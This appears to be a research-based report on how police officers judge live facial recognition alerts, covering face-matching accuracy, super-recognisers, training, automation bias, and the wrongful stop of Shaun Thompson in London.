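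The candidate-list result doesn't transfer directly to LFR, because an LFR alert proposes one match rather than eight. Searching a candidate list is closer to retrospective facial recognition. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* that Italian police use a system that returns 50 candidates, and that most of its operators are not experts in face matching. They tested 180 untrained people on a copy of the system, although participants first had to memorise the face they were looking for. When that face was missing from the list, participants made fewer false identifications if they saw several candidates together than if they saw them one at a time.

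### Old photographs, bad angles and other-race faces

People miss many more matches when the two photographs were taken months apart. In an experiment by Megreya and colleagues, people accepted 90% of same-person pairs when the photographs came from the same day, but only 70% when they were taken several months apart. *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition* reports this result and a similar fall, from 91.2% to 76.7%, in newer experiments.

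An age gap between a photograph and a live face mainly causes people to reject correct matches, because a person gradually looks less like their old photograph without necessarily looking more like somebody else. An old custody picture is therefore more likely to make an officer let a wanted person go than stop the wrong person. In Soho, for example, an officer rejected a correct match because the two faces seemed to be of different ages.

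Good image quality helps, but people still make many mistakes. Davis describes an experiment with broadcast-quality stills and professional studio portraits of actors, in which viewers wrongly rejected about 45% of the same-person pairs and wrongly accepted 27.5% of the pairs that showed different people. Matching was even harder when cameras were mounted above head height, apparently because the angle of the face differed from that in the photograph. In *Masked and elusive* (Sagana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 229 people compared surveillance videos with photographs and were significantly less accurate when the person in the video wore a mask.

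People generally find it harder to distinguish faces of another race, possibly because they have had less practice. But with the software-generated lists used by White and Dunn's team, participants of all kinds scored higher on non-white targets (52.3%) than on white ones (48.1%). The team had not designed the study to test this, but suggests that the software may have found closer look-alikes for white targets because it had more white faces to search. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white.

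If that is right, how hard an alert is to judge depends on who is on the watchlist and who is walking past, as well as on the officer's own background. A group that appears often both on the watchlist and among passers-by would produce more close look-alikes. Nobody seems to have measured this with police officers and real LFR alerts, so it is too early to say which groups officers misjudge most.

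### Quick decisions after long waits

*Understanding face matching* reports that time pressure reduces accuracy mainly when the two faces belong to different people, and that lack of sleep has a similar effect. An officer in a hurry is therefore more likely to accept a wrong alert.

It isn't clear how many seconds an officer needs. The Sydney passport staff saw each Glasgow pair for six seconds, yet scored about the same as members of the public who had no time limit. In the candidate-list study, people with no time limit took about ten seconds per list on average and got more than half of the lists wrong. A few extra seconds in the control room may still prevent some mistakes.

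Long sessions also make people worse at noticing that two photos show different people, while their accuracy on same-person pairs stays fairly stable. *Face matching in a long task* found that neither enforced rest nor moving people to another desk kept accuracy up. But participants in these studies matched one pair after another, whereas an LFR officer may wait hours for a single alert, as happened in Stratford. The experiments don't measure the different kind of tiredness that comes from waiting.

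### When wrong alerts are rare

People are also more likely to miss that two faces belong to different people when such pairs are rare. In most experiments, half of the pairs show different people. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that viewers missed a quarter of these pairs at that rate, but nearly half when only a tenth of the pairs showed different people. *You shall not pass* found that viewers made more mistakes on whichever kind of pair was rarer, whether the faces matched or not.

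*When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that working security staff also failed to detect rare fake identity cards. The size of the effect is less certain, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (January 2026) describes the evidence as mixed.

Wrong alerts were once so common that operators in Cardiff stopped trusting the system, but they are now rare. The Met makes roughly a thousand LFR arrests a year and counted only ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, so it classes at most about one alert in a hundred as wrong. If the laboratory findings apply, the risk has shifted from Cardiff operators rejecting the occasional correct alert to today's officers accepting the occasional wrong one.

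If officers received 1,000 alerts, 990 of them correct, and judged them as accurately as the Sydney passport staff judged living people, they would catch about nine of the ten wrong alerts. They would also reject about 59 correct ones, so most of their rejections would be mistakes. In the year that the Met counted ten false alerts, it left only four of those people alone, so its officers seem to reject far fewer alerts than the officers in this example would.

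Officers may have clearer matches to judge. They may also have stopped expecting the software to be wrong, or they may approach people when they are unsure because an identity check can settle the question. The Met's published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Officers also find out from an identity check when they have stopped the wrong person, but they don't get that feedback when they wrongly reject a match and a wanted person walks away.

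## Do super-recognisers, examiners or training do better?

People differ so much in their ability to match faces that a police force could improve its checks just by choosing who makes them. It could pick super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability with faces, or facial examiners, who learn to compare faces feature by feature for forensic reports. It could also train its existing officers. In experiments, super-recognisers and examiners do much better than ordinary people, but short training courses don't seem to help.

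### Who counts as a super-recogniser

The psychologists Richard Russell, Brad Duchaine and Ken Nakayama coined the term "super-recogniser" in 2009, after testing four people who said they had an extraordinary memory for faces. All four scored higher than all 25 ordinary participants, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*. Many researchers have since used a long version of the Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which people learn six faces and then pick them out in increasingly difficult pictures. A common cut-off is two standard deviations above the average, which about 2% of people would reach. Davis (2021), in *CCTV and the super-recognisers*, calls this threshold "somewhat arbitrary", because no gap in ability separates super-recognisers from everyone else.

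A memory test isn't ideal for choosing someone to judge LFR alerts, because the officer has both pictures and doesn't need to remember either. Stantić, Pounder and colleagues (2025) found in *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance* that super-recognisers as a group do better on separate tests of perception, memory and matching, but this isn't true of every individual. One man with an outstanding memory for faces did so badly on the Glasgow matching test that Davis's team suspected a mistake and asked him to retake it, and he scored lower the second time.

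### How the Met found its super-recognisers

The Met first noticed these officers because they identified so many suspects. It had set up a website called Caught on Camera to display pictures of wanted people, and about 25 of its 48,000 staff made a substantial share of the identifications. Davis's team began testing officers like these in April 2011. After the London riots that August, 20 of the officers it had tested identified 600 rioters, and one officer identified 190. In total, people identified about 4,000 rioters from images, while facial recognition software identified one.

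The Met later created a full-time unit. Its six members made more than 2,800 identifications from security-camera images after 2015, a quarter of the force's total for the period, according to a magazine published by Canada's national police, the RCMP. That count doesn't show how many identifications were wrong. The work also differs from judging an alert, because members of the unit often recognised suspects they had seen before, whereas an LFR officer usually compares two pictures of a stranger.

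Robertson, Noyes and colleagues (2016), in *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*, tested whether four members of the unit could also match strangers' faces. The four averaged 95.8% on the short Glasgow test, against 81.3% for the earlier group of young adults, who were police trainees. On a harder test with photographs of male models, the super-recognisers scored 90.3% and 54 students scored 73.6%. The super-recognisers also did better at telling celebrities from professional look-alikes in heavily pixelated pictures, scoring 93% against 73% for 30 students.

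Four people are too few to show how good a typical member of the unit was. Their results do fit those in *Solving the Border Control Problem* (Bobak, Dowsett and Bate, 2016), in which seven other super-recognisers took the Glasgow and models tests. These seven, as a group, beat the controls on both tests, although not every individual was clearly better.

### Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms on the same test

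The best-known comparison of these experts is by Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They gave 184 people the same 20 pairs of photographs, chosen because people and older software found them difficult. Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from strong evidence of different people to strong evidence of the same person. Student participants had to finish in one session, while everyone else had three months.

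Besides examiners and super-recognisers, Phillips and colleagues tested facial reviewers, who make quicker and less rigorous comparisons to produce leads for the police. They also tested fingerprint examiners, to show how well forensic specialists do without training in faces. Each person's score is roughly the chance that they rated a pair showing the same person higher than a pair showing different people. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

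| Group | Number tested | Median score | Share who beat 95% of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – |

Phillips and colleagues calculated the last column from a curve fitted to the students' scores.

The groups' scores overlapped a great deal. At least one examiner, one reviewer and one super-recogniser scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone who made no mistakes. The differences between examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers were not statistically significant. A job title is therefore only a rough guide to how well someone matches faces, and a force that wants accurate reviewers would have to test them individually.

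The examiners had three months, could use their laboratory tools and could take as long as they would over a real case, which must have helped. But the fingerprint examiners also had three months and still did worse than the face specialists, so extra time can't explain the whole difference. The result for super-recognisers is the least certain, because there were only 13 of them and they qualified in different ways. Ramon and Vowels criticise Phillips and colleagues for accepting people who had done well on any one of several tests.

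Phillips and colleagues also ran four algorithms on the same pairs. The oldest, from 2015, scored 0.68, the same as the median student. The best, from 2017, scored 0.96, better than 73% of the face specialists. That algorithm is now nine years old, so an officer who judges an alert today is probably worse at matching faces than the software that produced it. The officer's judgement is therefore useful mainly when people and software make different mistakes.

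### Catching the software's mistakes

Some evidence suggests that they do. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, compared ten algorithms with 177 people on 20 pairs of faces from a professional test for forensic laboratories. When a pair showed two different people, the less alike the faces looked to participants, the more similar the algorithms tended to rate them. If this holds for live alerts, people should find many of the software's mistakes easy to spot. But only seven of the 20 pairs showed different people, so the pattern may not hold for other faces.

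The Berlin police test that Ramon and Vowels used is more relevant, because its designers chose wrong answers that an algorithm had mistaken for the right person. The 68 officers who qualified as super-recognisers on laboratory tests beat the other 202 on all five parts. Their lead ranged from about 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations and was widest on the hardest part. Ramon helped develop the test and advises the Berlin police, but the officers' scores are public, so other researchers can check the analysis.

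Super-recognisers also do well on the candidate-list test, on which passport reviewers got fewer than half of the lists right. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 38 super-recognisers from the New South Wales police averaged 65.4% on the test, and the 11 who had met a stricter standard averaged 73.4%. Both groups were about as accurate as facial examiners but still got more than a quarter of the lists wrong.

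### Two seconds or thirty

Examiners are accurate partly because they work slowly. They compare the ears, nose, mouth and other features one by one. A forensic comparison typically takes days or weeks, whereas super-recognisers can often decide almost immediately.

Dunn and colleagues measured this difference with a test that showed each pair of faces for either two or 30 seconds. With two seconds, the super-recognisers scored 0.88 on the scale from 0.5 to 1 and clearly beat examiners who had taken the test in an earlier study. Those examiners had done no better than students when given two seconds. With 30 seconds, the super-recognisers scored 0.94 and the examiners matched them. Towler and Dunn's team found a similar pattern in seven super-recognisers from the general public.

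The professional test had no such time limit. Examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, while super-recognisers spent 1.1 hours. On the same type of scale, as a percentage, the 16 examiners averaged 91.0% and the 37 super-recognisers averaged 88.0%, which was not significantly different. A comparison group of 41 students and 65 Met officers with no professional experience of comparing faces averaged 76.2%.

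The two kinds of expert also made different mistakes. Super-recognisers leaned towards answering "same person", and nearly a third of their errors were confident claims that two different people were the same. Examiners made no errors of this kind, and they called about 9% of pairs inconclusive, which super-recognisers almost never did. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident end of the scale.

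This matters for LFR because wrongly deciding that two people are the same person leads to a wrong stop. Super-recognisers who worked for the police leaned towards "same person" even more than those from the general public. However, The Psychologist, a British psychology magazine, describes an earlier study in which police officers who often identified suspects were no more inclined than other people to say they recognised a face. That study tested memory for faces as well as matching, which could explain the different result.

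Towler and Dunn's team recommend super-recognisers for urgent work such as surveillance and searching crowds, where missing someone could be dangerous and further investigation can quickly correct a wrong match. In LFR, though, the further investigation is a police stop, so the person who was wrongly matched has to go through a stop for the error to be corrected.

### What training courses achieve

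Courses for staff who check faces usually last between an hour and five days, according to Weatherford and colleagues. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019), Towler, Kemp and colleagues reviewed 11 courses for police, passport and border staff and tested four of them. They gave participants face-matching tests before and after their course and compared their progress with that of people who had done other training.

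The short courses did not improve accuracy. Sixty students took one of two online courses, each lasting about an hour, and improved no more than students who learned about workplace safety. A half-day course taught in person did not help 204 Australian government staff, who averaged seven years' experience in face comparison, yet 93% of them believed they had improved. Towler and Kemp's team warns that courses like these could raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy, especially as fewer than half of the 11 courses mentioned that matching strangers' faces is difficult.

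A three-day course did slightly better. It taught 32 officers and civilian staff from a British police force to compare faces feature by feature, as examiners do. Their scores on the Glasgow test rose slightly but significantly, to 93%. But they did not improve significantly on pairs resembling their casework, which combined a clear picture, such as a custody photograph, with a poorer one, such as a security-camera still. They scored 72% on these after the course, and students without the training scored 71%. Poor pictures may not show enough detail for feature-by-feature comparison to help. This is discouraging for LFR, which involves similar pairs.

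The course also did not give trainees two abilities that set examiners apart: judging individual features more accurately and coping better with upside-down faces. Examiners may have gained their skill through years of practice under a senior colleague, or they may have had a talent for the work before they started. Researchers would have to follow trainees for several years to find out.

Feedback is a promising way to improve training, but a little of it isn't enough. All 11 courses, including the short ones that didn't work, had exercises where trainees found out whether they were right. Weatherford and colleagues recommend practice with feedback on varied pictures of each person. Towler and Kemp's team also recommends mentoring, citing an experiment by Andrew Dowsett and Mike Burton in which people who were poor at matching faces did better alone after working with a better partner.

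LFR officers would benefit most from practising on real alerts, including false ones. But forces must delete false alerts within 31 days, so they would struggle to build up a collection for training.

### How should the police choose?

Researchers agree that some officers are exceptionally good at recognising faces but disagree on how to find them. Davis's first study of the Met included officers who had made at least 15 identifications in a year. Most of the 36 officers did better than ordinary people on the tests, but many of the lowest scorers said they had identified suspects they knew well, sometimes the same person repeatedly, which takes no special talent. The Met nevertheless began to describe officers who made many identifications as super-recognisers.

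The Met's next method of selection was partly accidental. In December 2013, Davis's team put a set of trial tests on the force's internal website for an undergraduate project, mainly to see whether the computer system could run them. Nearly 1,500 people started them. In August 2014, senior managers asked for the names of the top scorers, and a few of them eventually joined the specialist unit. Davis acknowledges that the team had not designed the tests to measure ability accurately.

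Emma Portch, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, argues that the usual methods of selecting super-recognisers are limited and that recruits may not be as good as they first appear. Many come forward because they think they are unusually good at recognising faces, but people are poor judges of their own ability. In *When two fields collide* (2021), Bate, Portch and Mestry argue that part of the problem is that researchers who study how the mind recognises faces and those who study police work define super-recognisers differently and use different tests to find them.

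Official criticism has been about image comparison in general. In a final report as Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales, Gillian Tully wrote that no provider of image comparison held the correct accreditation. Tully also found "numerous" examples of poor practice and a continuing risk of miscarriages of justice, according to The Justice Gap, a legal affairs magazine. The warning was about evidence in court, but it is relevant to super-recognisers because Robertson and colleagues report that members of the Met's unit gave evidence based on their expertise. Portch, by contrast, writes that courts can't use super-recognisers' identifications as evidence.

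Researchers who favour selection argue for better testing. Davis recommends four kinds of test, covering short-term memory, long-term memory, face matching and finding faces in a crowd. Dunn and colleagues tried a simpler approach in New South Wales, where about 1,600 police staff completed three screening tests online. A lenient standard required a high average across the three tests, while a strict standard required a high score on every one. Of the 38 people who met the lenient standard and came in for further testing, 12 no longer reached the super-recogniser level for either memory or matching. All 11 who had also met the strict standard still did better than ordinary people.

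Strict standards can exclude capable officers, however. In Berlin, some officers who didn't qualify as super-recognisers on the laboratory tests did very well with real police images. Ramon and Vowels therefore want forces to test people on the work they will do and worry less about the label. Police Professional's *Research could improve recruitment and deployment of ‘super-recognisers’* (2018) reported that researchers at Bournemouth had made a similar case for assigning people by their strengths. By that reasoning, a force should choose its LFR officers with a quick matching test that pairs custody photographs with street-camera stills and includes plenty of look-alikes picked by software.

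### What carries over to live alerts

Examiners are a poor fit for live alerts because they lose their advantage when they have to hurry. Super-recognisers seem better suited to the work, but nobody has shown how well they do it. In the London trials, super-recognisers worked on the street while other officers judged the alerts in the control room, so the 14 wrong stops do not show how well they would have judged the pictures. Dunn and colleagues did not test live identity checks or follow their recruits into the job.

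The Met now requires special training for the engagement officers who judge its alerts. These officers need to learn when they may stop someone and how the system works, but Towler and Kemp's results give little reason to expect a short course to make them better at matching faces too. It is unclear whether any British force requires them to pass a face-matching test.

Such a test would be harder to introduce now that officers on the street receive the pictures themselves. Everyone on a street team who might act on an alert would have to be good at matching faces, whereas a control room needs only one or two good reviewers. The Met may have enough such people, since Davis estimated that 480 to 960 of its 48,000 staff would qualify as super-recognisers. But they would also have to be free for LFR duty and good at dealing with the people they stop.

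By the Met's own count, even perfect reviewers would have prevented only six wrong stops in the year to September 2025. Better reviewers might do more good by recognising correct alerts that other officers would reject. The benefit could also be greater in retrospective searches, where the right person may not be on the software's list.

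## Do reviewers defer to the software?

An officer who reviews an alert already knows that the software has matched the two faces. The officer may therefore accept a match that they would have rejected if they had compared the same pictures without an alert. This is called deference, or automation bias.

Psychologists test for deference by showing people pairs of faces with a verdict on whether they match. They have found that wrong verdicts lead people into mistakes, but also that people who work with very accurate software often overrule its correct verdicts, and so do worse than the software would alone.

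### Measuring deference

To measure deference, researchers need to know what people would have answered without the software. Suppose 20 out of 100 viewers wrongly judge two different people to be the same person when they see only the faces, and 35 out of 100 do so when a label says "same". The label has changed the answer for 15 viewers in 100. Researchers can make this comparison by showing the same pair to two groups, only one of which sees the label, or by asking each person to answer before and after seeing it.

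A change of answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because it is reasonable to rely on software that is usually right. If a reviewer judges 75% of pairs correctly, the software judges 97.6% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, the software will be right in about 93% of their disagreements. A reviewer who always deferred to the software would make far fewer mistakes, but would never catch one of the software's. The most useful evidence therefore comes from the pairs that the software gets wrong.

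### Labels that mislead

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) ran three experiments with 30 students in each. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. A label next to each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. The researchers assigned the labels themselves instead of using real software, and rotated them between students so that each pair appeared with every kind of label.

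In the first experiment, students had to ignore the labels. In the second, they had to check each pair carefully because some labels would be wrong. The table shows how often they judged the faces correctly.

| Instruction | Faces | Right label | No verdict | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
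| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels had a small effect on students even when they were trying to ignore them. The effect was much larger when students were checking the labels, which is closer to what an officer does with an alert. The bottom row, which is the most relevant to a wrong stop, shows that accuracy fell from 69% to 48% when two different people were labelled as the same person.

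In the third experiment, students saw no wrong labels until the last 70 pairs, and for the first 70 they were told after each answer whether it was right. In the last 70, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones for pairs of the same person, and 39 points lower for pairs of different people. Each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people, so the 39-point drop is based on 30 answers. But with both kinds of pair taken together, wrong labels reduced accuracy significantly more than in the first experiment.

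### Looking less carefully or needing less convincing

A label could cause these mistakes in two ways. It could draw people's attention away from the faces, or people could look just as carefully but need less resemblance to be convinced.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 376 volunteers in Maryland, and excluded 33 who made mistakes on pairs of famous faces. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the faces were of different people to absolutely certain that they were of the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others were told that a computer or another person had already judged each pair, and half of them saw a given pair labelled "same" while half saw it labelled "different".

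Volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of different-person pairs labelled "same" and 17% of those labelled "different". They correctly accepted 72% of true matches labelled "same" and 66% of those labelled "different". The labels therefore changed how readily people answered "same", whether or not the faces matched, but overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75%.

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate the two explanations, measuring both sensitivity (how well someone tells matching pairs from non-matching ones) and the criterion (how alike two faces have to look before that person says "same"). Sensitivity is the gap between the rate of correct acceptances and the rate of false ones, after converting both to standard deviations. It was 1.24 with "same" labels, 1.38 with "different" labels and 1.39 without labels, and these differences are within the margin of error. The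 criterion was lower with "same" labels (0.05) than with "different" labels (0.27), which means that people needed less resemblance to say "same".

So an officer could study both pictures properly and still be swayed by the alert. The effect on any one judgement was modest, 0.39 of a step on the seven-point scale, and would matter mainly when an officer was already close to accepting the match. It may also be smaller for LFR than the gap between "same" and "different" labels suggests, because officers never receive an alert that says "different". Volunteers without labels wrongly accepted 19% of different-person pairs, and the margin of error for that figure slightly overlaps the one for the 25%.

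It made almost no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though 18% of volunteers said they didn't trust other people to identify someone and only 8% said the same about computers. Automation bias in face matching may therefore be a case of deferring to any earlier opinion. In a control van, a colleague who announces a match could have as much influence as the alert.

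### Accurate software with a person in charge

Both studies used labels that were wrong far more often than modern software would be. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) made the task more realistic by starting from a real algorithm's output. Participants judged 84 pairs alone, then another 84 with the computer's answer on the screen. The algorithm had made no mistakes on these pairs, so the researchers reversed its answer on the closest calls.

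In the first of their five experiments, the simulated software was right about 82 of the 84 pairs, and participants knew that it was 97.6% accurate. With its help, the accuracy of 53 people rose from 75.5% to 83.5%. They still made about 14 mistakes each, when they would have made only two by copying the software every time. At least 12 of the 14 must therefore have come from overruling a correct answer.

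These participants didn't reliably catch the computer's mistakes either. When it was wrong, their accuracy was about 5 points lower on pairs of the same person and 15 points lower on pairs of different people than that of people who judged those pairs unaided. Each figure comes from only two pairs of faces, but later experiments with more errors found the same tendency.

Later studies found a similar shortfall. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) tested 160 people on the harder version of the Glasgow test. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 people who saw each pair only briefly.

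| Experiment | Software alone | People alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, answer only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Carragher and Hancock, answer and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Carragher and Hancock, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 95.0% | 82.2% | 91.3% |
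| Hua and colleagues | 92.3% | 65.3% | 78.9% |

In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues compared the results of the original five experiments with statistical models of how two decision-makers can combine their judgements. People's performance fitted some of the least efficient models.

Many people seem to expect to do worse with the software's help than the software would do alone. In the 2024 study, 127 of 160 participants predicted they would score below 95% with help from software they knew was 95% accurate. Those who said they trusted the software improved by a median of 10 points, compared with 6.25 points for those who didn't. A few participants reached 100% with its help, so a person can improve on good software, but most didn't.

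None of these experiments tested police officers. Most participants were students or paid volunteers with nothing at stake. Professionals who use a system every day may come to trust it more, which could bring their accuracy closer to the software's but also lead them to accept more of its mistakes.

### When people give way

People defer most when they are unsure. Hua and colleagues measured this by asking participants for an answer before and after showing them the software's. The faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, and participants couldn't look at them again. When participants called their first answer a guess, they switched to the software's answer on 30% of pairs if it was right and 33% if it was wrong. When they were "definitely" sure, they switched on 6.7% of pairs either way. These percentages include pairs on which the person and the software agreed from the start,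 but they suggest that people switched based on how sure they felt and had little sense of whether the software was right.

Difficult conditions could therefore increase deference. Hua and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often after seeing the faces for two seconds than for ten. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its starting level after two seconds of viewing and 31% after ten, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, so a real difference would have been hard to detect. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), people also relied more on the algorithm's answer when masks covered part of the faces.

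**Seeing the score.** A similarity score could help people decide when to doubt an alert, since alerts that score just above the threshold are more likely to be wrong. Carragher and Hancock found that adding a score made no significant difference to accuracy. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* also found no difference in accuracy, but the score affected how people used the software. It tested 110 Londoners on 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed different people. People who saw the score changed their confidence less when it was close to the threshold. People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" changed their confidence just as much in those cases, and were more inclined to say "match" overall.

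The bare verdict may not have caused that inclination. A separate group who judged the same pairs without any software leaned towards "match" about as much, probably because nine pairs in ten did match. Seeing the score seems to have prevented a habit that people would have picked up even without the software.

A score can mislead as well. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a picture of a perpetrator with three candidates whom facial recognition had supposedly found. They rated the candidate with a randomly assigned high confidence score as looking most like the perpetrator. In a second task, randomly assigned details that suggested guilt had the same effect, and people picked out the candidate with those details most often. An LFR alert can include both kinds of information,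 a score and a listed offence.

**Knowing the accuracy.** Telling people the software's exact accuracy made no significant difference in Carragher and Hancock's experiments. Carragher and Hancock also tested software that was right only 54.8% of the time. People who used it did no better or worse than they had alone, even when they had been told only that it would be right on "most" pairs. They must have noticed that its answers were poor and given them little weight.

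**Past mistakes.** Since people can learn to distrust bad software, they may also learn to trust software that never seems to fail, as Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment suggests. Officers using LFR today are in a similar position, because wrong alerts are so rare that an officer could work many deployments without seeing one.

People do not reliably catch the software's mistakes, even obvious ones. Carragher and Hancock gave two groups software that was right 90.5% of the time. For one group, it failed on pairs of faces that almost everyone judges correctly, and for the other, on the hardest pairs. The two groups scored 82.9% and 83.1%, although the researchers had expected the first to correct the easy mistakes and beat the software. Even on the easy pairs, people did worse when the software was wrong.

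**Judging first.** Hua and colleagues found that asking people to give an answer before they see the software's verdict doesn't stop them from deferring to it, although participants might have kept their answers more often if they could have looked at the faces again. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on whether people rely less on advice that doesn't appear alongside the faces, including advice that they have to request. They concluded that the best design depends on the setting.

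### Why acceptance rates can't settle it

There were some signs of deference in the trials. Welsh operators read high scores aloud, high scores swayed some decisions in London towards a stop, and a Cardiff operator lost faith in the system after a run of bad alerts. This fits the experiments, but nobody recorded what these officers would have decided from the same pictures without an alert.

A force's acceptance rate also can't show whether its officers defer to the software. If 990 out of 1,000 alerts are right, an officer who approves alerts without looking will accept 100% of them, and a perfect reviewer will accept 99%. A low rate is just as hard to interpret, because it may only mean that the software produces many bad alerts, as it did in Cardiff.

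Looking only at the wrong alerts helps, but it isn't enough to show whether officers deferred to the software either. The Met officers who recently spoke to six wrongly flagged people may have deferred, or the faces may have been so alike that most people would have accepted the match unprompted. Officers may also have had doubts and decided to ask anyway, as they did with Shaun Thompson.

Researchers could separate these explanations by mixing the pictures from real alerts with pairs the software had not flagged, then showing them to other officers without revealing which were which. If fewer of these officers accepted the wrong matches, the difference would be a fair estimate of deference to the software. No published study appears to have done this with LFR alerts, and it would be difficult because forces soon delete false alerts.

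### Does it help to let people overrule the software?

If modern software matches faces better than most of the people who check it, letting them overrule it could do more harm than good. Carragher and Hancock's figures support this view, since their participants introduced at least six times as many mistakes as the software had made. On this view, the main problem is that people defer too little.

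But overall accuracy is a poor guide to the value of checking an alert, because it counts accepting a wrong match and rejecting a correct one as equally bad. A reviewing officer can only accept or reject the suggested match. If officers stop people only after accepting an alert, rejecting one can't cause a wrong stop, although it may let a wanted person walk away. With wrong alerts so rare, reviewers as accurate as the Sydney passport staff would reject far more correct matches than wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the missed people were wanted for and what a wrong stop involves, which a face-matching experiment can't measure.

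Howard and colleagues also point out that people can recognise situations the software wasn't built for, such as somebody holding up a photograph to fool the camera. This argument is strongest for officers on the street, who can see much more than the two pictures. It is weaker for someone at a screen, given how often Carragher and Hancock's participants missed obvious mistakes.

There is better evidence that people and software use partly different information. In the study of Londoners, people's ratings of how alike two faces looked correlated only at 0.54 with the software's scores when both faces belonged to the same person, and at 0.43 for the few pairs of different people. Studies that Carragher and Hancock review found that averaging independent judgements from people and software can be more accurate than either alone. People's judgements are therefore worth having even when the software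 is better on average, but they lose much of their value if people see the software's answer first.

It is unclear whether better reviewers would also use the software better. In the study of Londoners, people who did well alone also achieved more of their possible improvement when they had help. Carragher and Hancock found no such link in their first experiment. A force that chose reviewers for their skill with faces would probably get more accurate judgements, but it couldn't assume that they would know when to overrule an alert.

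## What happens to a person stopped on a wrong match?

When officers accept a wrong alert and stop someone, the stop usually lasts until that person can show who they are. According to the Met's recent figures, this takes less than five minutes. But one Londoner says officers kept him for about half an hour in 2024, and people wrongly identified by other kinds of facial recognition search have spent hours or months in custody.

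### How people prove who they are

The quickest way for the person to prove who they are is to show a passport or driving licence. The officer still has to decide whether the photograph shows the person holding it. When Sydney passport staff did this task, they accepted one wrong photograph in seven. The risk of such a mistake is much lower in the street, because few people carry a stranger's passport.

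Officers can also look up the person on the watchlist in the Police National Computer, the main database of people known to the police. The wanted person's record may not fit the person they have stopped.

Fingerprints are more reliable than either, because they differ even between relatives who look alike. A scan in the street can help clear a person whose fingerprints the police have never taken. Suspects photographed in custody have usually given their fingerprints there too, so the scanner should find a record if the person is the suspect. But a scan can also lead to an arrest for something else, as happened to one wrongly matched person in Soho.

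During the trials, refusing the scanner could lead to arrest. The Met's current policy, as Holgate and Farbey quote it, is more cautious. Officers should not treat an alert "on its own" as sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain anyone, and should make more enquiries first. The policy makes an exception for a "non-compliant subject". An officer who honestly believes they have to arrest or detain the person before making those enquiries may do so, but must then make them as soon as they reasonably can and review the decision.

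A person who refuses to cooperate may be more likely to be detained, although refusing doesn't make the match any more likely to be right. Whether the officer has the legal power to detain them is a separate question.

### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson was on his way home from a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that patrols parts of London to keep young people away from violence. He walked past a live facial recognition deployment near London Bridge station, and the software matched him to his brother.

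Officers stopped Thompson while looking for his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breaching bail, and the original allegation against him was that he had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm.

Nobody disputes that the alert happened or that the software found the brothers' faces very similar. Holgate and Farbey also record that officers doubted Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but questioned him and made him prove his identity anyway. When he declined to give his fingerprints, the officers threatened him with arrest. They ended the stop after considering the Police National Computer's information about his brother, and used a copy of Thompson's passport photograph on his phone to confirm his identity.

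In the BBC's *'Facial recognition tech mistook me for wanted man'*, Thompson said the officers told him he was a wanted man and, when he asked what for, replied, "that's what we're here to find out". He found them "intimidating" and "aggressive", and said they let him go only after about 30 minutes, when he showed them the passport photograph.

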